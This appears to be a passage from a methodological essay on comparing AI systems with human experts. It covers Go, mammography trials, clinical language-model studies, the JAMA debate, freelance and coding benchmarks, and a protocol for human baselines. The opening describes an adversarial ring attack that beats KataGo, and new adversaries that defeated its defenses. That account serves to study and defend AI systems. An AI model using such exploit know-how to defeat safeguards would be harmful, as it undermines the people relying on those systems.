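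People can carry out the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. No human could expect that result from ordinary play, and the lower end of the confidence interval for his win rate is 68%.

A match against champions estimates how often a program beats opponents like them, but an unbeatable program must also beat the opponent best able to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games but always loses to one trick, which one opponent in 10,000 knows. Its average win rate is 99.89%, and a 60-game match, like AlphaGo's online series, would have only about a 0.6% chance of revealing the weakness. Once somebody publishes the trick, that average no longer predicts how the program will do against opponents who want to win.

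KataGo learned by playing itself and seldom built these rings in those games, so it got little practice at defending them. A single rating per player also can't capture strength in Go, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, which otherwise plays badly.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested this defense and two others: training KataGo against a series of new adversaries, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack. But the team then trained a fresh adversary against each defended program, and these won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

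Professionals who play normally still lose to KataGo, so the finding limits the claim of AI superiority at Go to ordinary play. DeepStack's designers had looked for this kind of weakness before anyone else could, by running their poker program against one built to exploit it. Few developers of game programs have done the same.

### Breast screening, with and without the radiologist

Studies like Google's 2020 comparison on old mammograms left open whether AI would do as well on new patients in a working clinic. In most European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, so an AI system could join them or replace one or both. The ScreenTrustCAD study tested all of these options at once by having two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022.

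| Who read the mammograms | Women found to have cancer | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

The non-inferiority margin, set in advance, allowed a loss of up to 15% of cancers, and all three arrangements with AI met it easily. The result for AI alone is impressive because the comparison was with two radiologists rather than one. But the AI worked alone only in the first reading. Whenever any reader flagged a woman, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call her back, so the study doesn't show what would happen if no human looked at the images.

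MASAI, also in Sweden, is a randomized trial of AI working with radiologists. About 106,000 women took part from 2021 to 2022. In one group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists then read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Its radiologists found cancer in 338 of 53,043 women, against 262 of 52,872 in the other group, and false alarms were about equally common. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next appointment. Results reported in January 2026 showed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That met the trial's standard for non-inferiority but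 does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Sensitivity rose from 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8% to 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%. The radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

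A larger German study, PRAIM, had a similar result. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the analysis could not correct for.

*AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests*, an article in the magazine *Reason*, cites the Swedish trial among its evidence. Radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't support that headline. It supports a more useful claim, that one radiologist with good software can usually do the work of two.

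### Language models and real patients

Most of the evidence on language models comes from written cases, but some newer studies used the records of real patients. In one, published in *Science* in April 2026 and described by Reason, researchers in Boston gave OpenAI's o1-preview the records of emergency patients. At the first stage, when staff decide how urgent a case is, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases. Two experienced physicians did so in 55.3% and 50%. The physicians who graded the answers didn't know which came from the model.

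These percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 of 76 patients, so the model beat the better physician by nine patients, and two physicians are too few to represent emergency doctors in general. The blogger allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model's lead shrank as more information about the patients arrived. The other five experiments in the *Science* study compared the model with physicians' scores from earlier publications. Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, told Narang (2026) that the results validate the model's diagnostic ability on real clinical data but don't mean that simply deploying it would improve care.

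In practice, however, someone has to question the patient before there is a complete record to work from. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on simulated tests of Google's AMIE, a language-model system for medical conversations. Physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors.

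*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE on 100 patients with urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before seeing a doctor, while a physician watched the conversation and could stop it, though none had to. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%.

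AMIE did not repeat its large lead from the simulations when three blinded evaluators rated its diagnosis lists and treatment plans against the doctors'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or the safety of the plans (p = 1.0), and they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

The study's conditions do not support a claim about AI alone. The doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit, so the study compared AMIE with doctors who had seen its answer. That may have narrowed the difference between them. The doctors could also examine the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant and those with mental health complaints. With 100 patients, the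 study was also too small to show that AMIE and the doctors perform equally well.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a larger trial with a narrower purpose. At two hospitals in western China, 2,069 participants either talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or saw the specialist directly. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 without, a reduction of 28.7%, and patients found communication easier. Specialists spent an extra 0.18 minutes reading the report, much less than the 1.27 minutes saved.

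Specialists in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so the trial doesn't show whether a nurse's notes would have worked as well. It also doesn't test whether the chatbot diagnoses better than a doctor. Tao and colleagues detected no change in the specialists' decisions.

The best test so far of whether AI improves patient outcomes comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and suggested changes. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

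Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, the data settle little about whether AI reduced failures. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, and detecting a modest effect on serious events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

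The officers with AI did write better notes. Reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

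### The dispute over the JAMA article

The officers' reluctance to follow good advice fits an argument in an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*. The piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal. Its argument has three steps.

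The argument's first step is that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) lists them as gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. The second step is that when AI alone is better than people alone, adding a person makes the result worse. Medical Economics reports that the article cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that found this pattern. The article attributes the pattern to people's distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill that comes from relying on them. The third step is a forecast that AI will be ready to work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

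John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, criticized the evidence for the first step. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired report, he objected that some of the cited studies are simulations rather than the blinded trials that medicine treats as its gold standard, and that some studies contradict the article's conclusion.

According to Medical Economics, the article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated exams. The two sides disagree about how much that matters. The AMIE simulations used actors as patients, but they were blinded, so the judges didn't know which consultations came from the AI. A simulated study can therefore compare a skill fairly and still be a poor predictor of what happens in a clinic.

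Some of the evidence has also weakened since August. The article cites the fourfold lead that Microsoft's diagnostic system had over physicians, but that lead shrank in October when physicians could look things up.

Whyte's example of a contradictory study was *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

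The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when Bean and colleagues gave them the scenarios directly, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, often because participants left out important details. The participants then listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of doing so. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

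In a reply published by the physician Robert Wachter (Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were not ill but were passing on somebody else's case, and could describe the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". That is a fair criticism, and the models in the study also date from 2024. But real patients leave things out too, and the objection doesn't explain why similar messages got opposite advice. Bean and colleagues included no doctors in the comparison, so their study can't show that doctors are better than AI, but it does show that a high score on written cases is a poor guide to how well the same model works with the public.

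In their reply, Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely instead on a 2025 study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits to an online clinic. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and suggested treatment, and a physician then saw the patient and made a separate decision. Physicians who reviewed the visits rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of cases and the treating physicians' in 67%. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* breaks down the 199 cases in which the AI and the physician disagreed. In 111 of them, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, and the worse one came from the physician 71 times and from the AI 40 times. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

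This is the best evidence for the *JAMA* article's first step, because the patients were real and the AI collected the information itself. But the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they judged the advice rather than the patients' outcomes. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also stress that the physicians did worse even with access to the AI's suggestions. That would support the second step, but Zeltzer and colleagues didn't know whether the physicians had looked at the suggestions. They concluded only that such a tool could improve decisions about common complaints.

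In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers, and AI alone found 246. The average pattern in the 106 experiments applies to tasks at which AI is clearly better than people, but in breast screening AI alone was about as good as two radiologists. Whether a doctor's involvement helps therefore depends on the size of the AI's lead on the task. The Kenyan results suggest that it also depends on whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

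Other critics accept much of the evidence but question what follows from it. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, points out that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that better steps don't always lead to healthier patients. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but the failure rate did not. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given a prepared set of facts, and expects it to learn to collect the facts too, but thinks the article undervalues what doctors do besides diagnosis and treatment. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, Whyte similarly argues that medicine "is not a collection of tasks".

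The Medical Republic also objects to the authors' interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. *JAMA* disclosed these ties, but its press release described the opinion piece as a peer-reviewed study, and Forbes called it new research. These interests are a reason to check how the authors selected studies, but they don't make the studies wrong. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

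There is strong evidence that AI often gives better answers to well-prepared questions. But neither side can cite a large trial in which AI treated patients without a doctor and researchers then measured their health, so the claim that AI alone gives better care is still a prediction.

### Contest wins and paid work

Programming has a similar gap between tests and jobs. OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at AtCoder in 2026. But contest problems have exact rules and automatic scoring, while paying clients often give vague instructions and judge the result by eye.

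The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, video, data analysis and games, so only some involve programming. The median project took the professional about 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

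In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. With a sample this size, chance could move the 41.3% by about six points either way, far less than the increase of almost 39 points in 13 months.

In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Both models had matched or beaten the best of several human researchers on TasteVal, the test of planning AI experiments, so a model can equal top experts at one demanding skill and still fail about four out of five ordinary freelance jobs. The index probably understates the models' ability a little, because it judges each project against one professional's work. A second professional wouldn't always match that work, so a typical human would score below 100%.

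METR measured that second quantity for software. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared project, reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. The agents had written them for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repair tasks that counts a task as solved if the new code passes automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed the original human solutions without knowing who had written them, and accepted 68%, even though the projects had adopted all of them.

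METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human changes as its baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of the AI changes that passed the tests, for example, the AI's rate would be half the human rate. By this method, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to adopt. METR did not treat this result as a lasting limit on what AI can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after criticism.

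Maintainers accept AI-written changes more often when a person works with the AI. In 2025 Miku Watanabe and colleagues followed 567 changes that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar changes written by people. The developers chose which tasks to give the AI and could discard its failures before submitting. Many programmers now work this way, but it makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of the AI alone.

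### The claims and their verdicts

| Claim | Main weakness | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo is better than the best Go players (2016) | Five games against Lee Sedol | 60–0 online and 3–0 against the top-ranked player in 2017 | Held |
| Go programs are superhuman | Tested only against ordinary play | Amateurs can win with the ring attack, and three defenses failed in 2024 | Held in a narrower form: ordinary play |
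| Libratus and Pluribus beat poker professionals (2017, 2019) | Noisy results, and a narrow margin for Pluribus | Reanalysis of Pluribus's public records in 2026 was too noisy to confirm or contradict its margin | Held for Libratus; held in a narrower form for Pluribus |
| AlphaStar beats StarCraft professionals (2018) | View of the whole map, one race, fast bursts | Lost a live game, then reached the top 0.2% under stricter rules | Held in a narrower form: professional level, not superhuman |
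| OpenAI Five beats strong Dota 2 teams (2018) | Few games and a small pool of characters | Lost to two professional teams, then beat the world champions | Overturned for a time, then held for the reduced game |
| AI reads chest X-rays better than radiologists (2017) | Four radiologists | A 2018 successor matched nine radiologists on 11 of 14 conditions | Held in a narrower form: similar on most conditions |
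| AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists (2020) | Old cases and six readers | AI replaced one of two readers in Swedish trials without a loss of cancers found | Held in a narrower form: with a radiologist |
| Microsoft's system diagnoses four times as well as doctors (2025) | Doctors had no references | The ratio fell to 2.3 with references and 1.7 on emergency cases | Held in a narrower form: a smaller lead over generalists |
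| AI alone gives better medical care than doctors (2026) | Mostly simulated cases | Similar diagnoses with 100 real patients; no trial of AI alone has measured patients' health | Unresolved |
| AI beats the best contest programmers (2025) | Lost to the 2025 champion; one problem per final | Won both AtCoder finals in 2026 | Held for contests |
| AI can do professionals' paid work | Contests and automatic tests differ from jobs | 2.5% of freelance projects in 2025 and 41.3% in 2026 | Unresolved: fewer than half of projects, but rising fast |

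## A protocol for a sound comparison

Researchers could have avoided most of the weaknesses in that table by making a few decisions before testing anyone. The nine steps below put those decisions in order. The first eight belong in a written plan, and testing starts only when the plan is complete.

1. Write down the claim and the estimand. The researchers draft the sentence they hope to publish, such as "the system diagnoses these conditions more accurately than the average specialist", and name the number that would support it. This comes first because a claim about the best specialist needs different people and a different analysis from a claim about the average one.

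2. Define "expert" and recruit by a stated rule. The rule might be specialists with at least five years of practice, invited at random from a national register. Without one, researchers tend to test whichever colleagues are willing. The right population depends on the claim. *Measuring progress* toward human-level AI in general calls for ordinary people, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That group would be a poor yardstick for a claim about doctors.

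3. Give people and AI the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples and answer format. The tasks must also be new to both. Developers usually adjust an AI system's instructions until it does well, and if they do this on the test questions, the AI has rehearsed the exam and the doctors have not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test.

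4. Choose the numbers of people and tasks by simulation. A program invents doctors of varying skill and cases of varying difficulty, generates answers with the gap the researchers hope to detect, and analyzes them as planned. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of invented studies that reach significance is the power. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers ran 2,000 simulations and aimed for 90% power. They needed only 250 questions to tell AI (87.7% accurate in an earlier study) from people (80.6%), but 1,500 to tell AI from people working with AI (89.3%).

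5. Set the pay, session length, practice and tools. An hourly rate plus a fixed bonus for each right answer rewards effort at every level of skill. Sessions should be no longer than the experts' normal work, with the references they normally use. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid the experts in their TasteVal study to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. Such measures can reduce the laboratory effect, doctors' tendency to do worse in studies than at work, but they can't reproduce the pressure of a real patient.

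6. Blind the graders. Everyone who scores an answer or affects the result should be unaware of whether it came from a person or a machine. In TasteVal, the AI agent that ran the experiments received no information about which kind of participant had designed them, as Jaffe and Sherburn explain.

7. Plan for dropouts and refusals. Suppose 60 doctors start, and the 10 who quit were averaging 65% while the other 50 average 77%. The average for all 60 is 75%, so leaving out the quitters raises the human baseline by two points. AI systems drop out too. Two models refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, then checked that scoring every model on the other seven changed little. If the claim is about a tool in daily use, a refusal should count as a failure.

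8. Register the plan publicly, including the main analysis and the rule for stopping. If researchers make ten independent comparisons and no real difference exists, they have a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI tests, therefore includes questions about which analyses the researchers fixed in advance and how they dealt with multiple comparisons.

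9. Release the raw results, meaning each person's answer to each task, with names removed, so that others can recalculate the human scores, as Declerck and colleagues recommend. If publishing the questions would let future models train on them, the researchers can publish the answers and show the questions only to an independent body.

### How many doctors

Suppose an AI system gets 80% of a kind of case right, specialists average 75%, and the specialists' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. With unlimited cases, they need

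(2.8 × 8 / 5)² ≈ 20 doctors.

The multiplier 2.8 is correct only if researchers know the spread of doctors' skill exactly. If they have to estimate it from the doctors in the comparison, they need 22 or 23 doctors.

Real studies have limited cases, and these raise the number. In the variance formula for reader studies, the total must not exceed (5/2.8)² = 3.19 for this design to work. Suppose the gap between the AI and the average doctor has a standard deviation of 40 points from case to case, as in the invented test in the opening section, and the interaction variance is 1,200. If every doctor judges every case, the requirement is

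64/R + 1,600/C + 1,200/(R × C) ≤ 3.19

where R is the number of doctors and C the number of cases.

| Cases | Doctors needed | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 20 | |
| 4,000 | 23 | 92,000 |
| 2,000 | 27 | 54,000 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 41,000 |
| 750 | 62 | 46,500 |
| 600 | 126 | 75,600 |
| 500 | Impossible | |

With 500 cases, the random variation from the choice of cases is too large for any number of doctors to make up for. If the researchers claim only that the AI is better on these particular 1,000 cases, that source of variation disappears and about 20 doctors are enough instead of 41.

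In a fully crossed design, everyone does every task. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behavior in games, had 50 people each complete all 24 tasks under the same rules as the AI models. That is practical with 24 tasks but not with 1,000 written cases, which would take each doctor 167 hours at ten minutes per case.

The researchers can instead divide the 1,000 cases into ten batches of 100 and assign five doctors to each batch. Each doctor judges 100 cases, which takes about 17 hours, and each case still gets five opinions. The variance is

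64/50 + 1,600/1,000 + 1,200/5,000 = 3.12,

which meets the requirement. The study needs 50 doctors instead of 41, but only 5,000 judgments instead of 41,000. Most of the savings come from dropping judgments that added little, because the 41st opinion on a case reveals almost nothing about how hard it is.

These numbers depend on guesses about how much doctors and cases vary. A small pilot study gives better estimates of that variation, and simulations with higher and lower values show how much the numbers change.

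### Better, or no worse

A superiority test shows that the AI is better than the doctors if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead is above zero. In a non-inferiority test, the AI passes if the whole interval is above minus the margin that the researchers fixed in advance. The 50-doctor design gives an interval of about ±3.5 points, so the two tests can give different results.

| AI's measured lead | 95% interval | Superior? | Non-inferior, 5-point margin? | Non-inferior, 10-point margin? |
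|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1.5 to 8.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +2 | −1.5 to 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −2 | −5.5 to 1.5 | No | No | Yes |
| −5 | −8.5 to −1.5 | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the AI is significantly worse than the doctors and still counts as non-inferior under the wider margin. Doubling the margin also cuts the required sample to about a quarter, which gives researchers a reason to prefer wide margins. The margin should therefore reflect how much harm patients could accept in return for the AI's other benefits, regardless of the study's size.

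Superiority is the right test when the claim is that the AI is better, or when using it has drawbacks or risks that only better results would justify. Non-inferiority suits a system with a different advantage, such as an AI that can ease a shortage of radiologists by replacing one of the two who read each breast screening scan. Researchers can plan both tests in a fixed order, testing for superiority only if the AI passes the non-inferiority test, and they don't need a stricter significance threshold for the second.

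Two studies of AI that detects prostate cancer on scans show how much the margin and the human baseline matter. PI-CAI, an international study, had a registered protocol to test whether AI was non-inferior to a panel of radiologists, according to *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports the result on 1,000 examinations from the Netherlands and Norway, where the AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists had 0.86. At the same specificity as the radiologists, the AI found 6.8% more of the serious cancers.

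In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a study of 252 British patients, a different AI system also had an AUC of 0.91, but the radiologists had 0.95. The researchers accepted a difference of up to 10% and reported that the AI was non-inferior. An AI with an AUC of 0.87 could have passed the same test, given enough patients. The British radiologists' figure came from their original reports, written with the support of a team of other specialists, which may partly explain why they did so much better than the PI-CAI panel.

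### Three human scores side by side

The 50-doctor design can supply an average score, a best score and a pooled score without extra testing. Each case has five opinions, so the researchers can pool them by majority vote. To find the best doctor without rewarding luck, they can score each doctor on their first 50 cases, pick the highest scorer, and report only that doctor's score on the other 50.

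| Human baseline | Expected score | AI's lead at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 50 doctors | 75 | +5 |
| Majority vote of five doctors | About 80 | About 0 |
| Best doctor, chosen on one half of the cases and scored on the other | About 89 | About −9 |

The figure for the vote assumes that doctors find many of the same cases hard (a case variance of 600, with difficulty following a beta distribution). If they made their mistakes independently, the vote would reach 90%. The best doctor's score is the least reliable of the three because it is based on 50 cases, so the AI's lead over that doctor has an interval of about ±15 points. The average score of the ten doctors who did best on the first half would be steadier. An accurate headline is that the AI is better than the average specialist and about level with a vote of five.

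### What the existing standards require

Several published standards cover parts of this protocol. None of the five in the table sets a minimum number of experts, a rate of pay or a maximum session length.

| Standard | Applies to | What researchers should report about people | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (2025) | AI developers' chemical and biological tests | Number, qualifications, recruitment, scores, time, tools and motivation | Recommends sample-size calculations but doesn't require them |
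| International Network (2026) | Automated tests by outside evaluators | Evidence that any human baseline is statistically robust | Leaves out expert assessments |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trials of AI in health care | Users' expertise, sample size, blinding and losses | Treats clinicians mainly as users of the AI |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | The first small-scale use of AI with patients | How they recruited and trained users, and chose their number | Leaves out AI that replaces clinicians |
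| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies of language models in health care | Graders' qualifications and agreement, and the method of comparison with humans | No items on the number, pay or time of the humans compared |

STREAM has the most detailed rules on human baselines, with a minimum level and a full-credit level. Only full credit requires developers to describe how they recruited and motivated people and how uncertain the scores are. A developer with no human baseline must explain why, for example because the test would be illegal for people to take or because weaker models already far exceed experts. The developer must then offer another basis for comparison, such as danger thresholds agreed by a panel of specialists.

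Even full credit doesn't guarantee a useful baseline, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. In its model example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, which is far too imprecise to detect a 5-point gap. The example's bonuses also fail to reward some improvements. Experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50 for a score above 60%, $100 above 70% and $200 above 80%, so someone who expects to score 73% earns no more by reaching 78%.

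The International Network's guide is the newest, and ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, contributed to it. It covers only tests that software or a language model can grade, and explicitly excludes expert assessments and studies of how much AI helps people. It recommends using statistical power calculations, where possible, to choose the number of questions.

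The three medical guidelines cover different stages of research. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials, including the exact version of the AI. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, which is for systems that support clinicians and covers how users differ and how they improve with practice. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to specify how they compared a model with humans, in a single item that also covers comparisons with other models. It requires only studies in working clinics to state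 whether the researchers registered them.

Medicine has a tool for judging comparisons between AI and clinicians, but it is for people who review studies after publication. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a set of questions about bias in comparisons of two tests. Reviewers check, for instance, whether the AI and the clinicians judged the same cases or were randomly assigned cases, and whether each did so without knowing the other's answers.

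Researchers follow these standards unevenly. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials reported a median of 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, although only 10 mentioned using the guideline and only 3 of 52 journals endorsed or required it. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found much worse compliance with DECIDE-AI in a small group of studies, which reported a median of 3.5 of 17 items. Only one of six studies described the people who used the system. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found some details missing from all three.

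General AI tests are weaker still. In the audit for *HumanVQA*, only one of the reports with a human baseline gives the screen resolution, which matters in a test of vision. Pay is also poorly documented. Kaur and colleagues found that nine of the 97 studies they reviewed didn't describe any payment. They offer a template for recording a payment scheme and the reasons for it, and a public collection of past schemes.

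### Cost and speed

Good human baselines are expensive. At $200 an hour, the rate in STREAM's example, the 50-doctor design would cost about $167,000 for the doctors' time alone, and having 41 doctors judge all 1,000 cases would cost nearly $1.4 million. TasteVal's 24 human attempts cost about $219,000. These sums are large for a university group but small for a company that spends many millions on training a model.

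Speed is a more serious objection, because a model may be obsolete before anyone publishes a comparison with it. Gallifant and colleagues point out that language models develop faster than journals can review studies. The review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that AI progress could outpace reporting checklists too. Some companies have also given their safety teams only days or hours to consider test results before a release, which is too little time to recruit 50 doctors.

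How fast a measurement goes out of date depends on what the researchers measured. On TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier, which rises as they need less computing time to match an expert, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. A six-month-old measurement of it would be too low by a factor of about four. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so a six-month-old measurement of quality would be too low by a factor of about 1.3.

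The best reply to the speed objection is that most of the delay comes from testing people, which researchers can do before the model exists. Human ability changes slowly, so the same 5,000 judgments can serve as the baseline for each new model. Running a new model takes little time, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the same human results.

Test cases that will be reused must stay private, or later models may train on them. The more models researchers test on the same cases, the more likely it is that the top score is partly luck. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 82.4% on 1,000 cases. Models tend to share errors, so the real effect is probably smaller, but testing the winner on new cases would remove it. A baseline of doctors working without AI also becomes less relevant as more doctors use it.

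Smaller crossed designs, like the ten batches of 100 cases, do more to reduce cost than to save time. But they let researchers add a batch of new cases each year without repeating the whole study, and the new cases also replace any that have leaked.

Researchers can also make their claims in stages, as drug developers do. Vasey and colleagues describe a sequence for medical AI that runs from tests on past data, to silent tests in which the system judges current patients but nobody acts on its answers, to small-scale use with patients, and then to large comparative trials. Each stage supports a stronger claim. After the first, a developer can say that a named version of a system beat the average specialist on a given set of cases. The developer can repeat that test within days when a new version appears, and can't assume the old result still holds, because a new version isn't always better,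 as GPT-5.5's results on Microsoft's complex cases showed.

The last stage can't go much faster. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial reported its main result more than three years after the last mammograms. Better models would not have shortened the wait much, because the cancers the researchers were counting took up to two years to appear.
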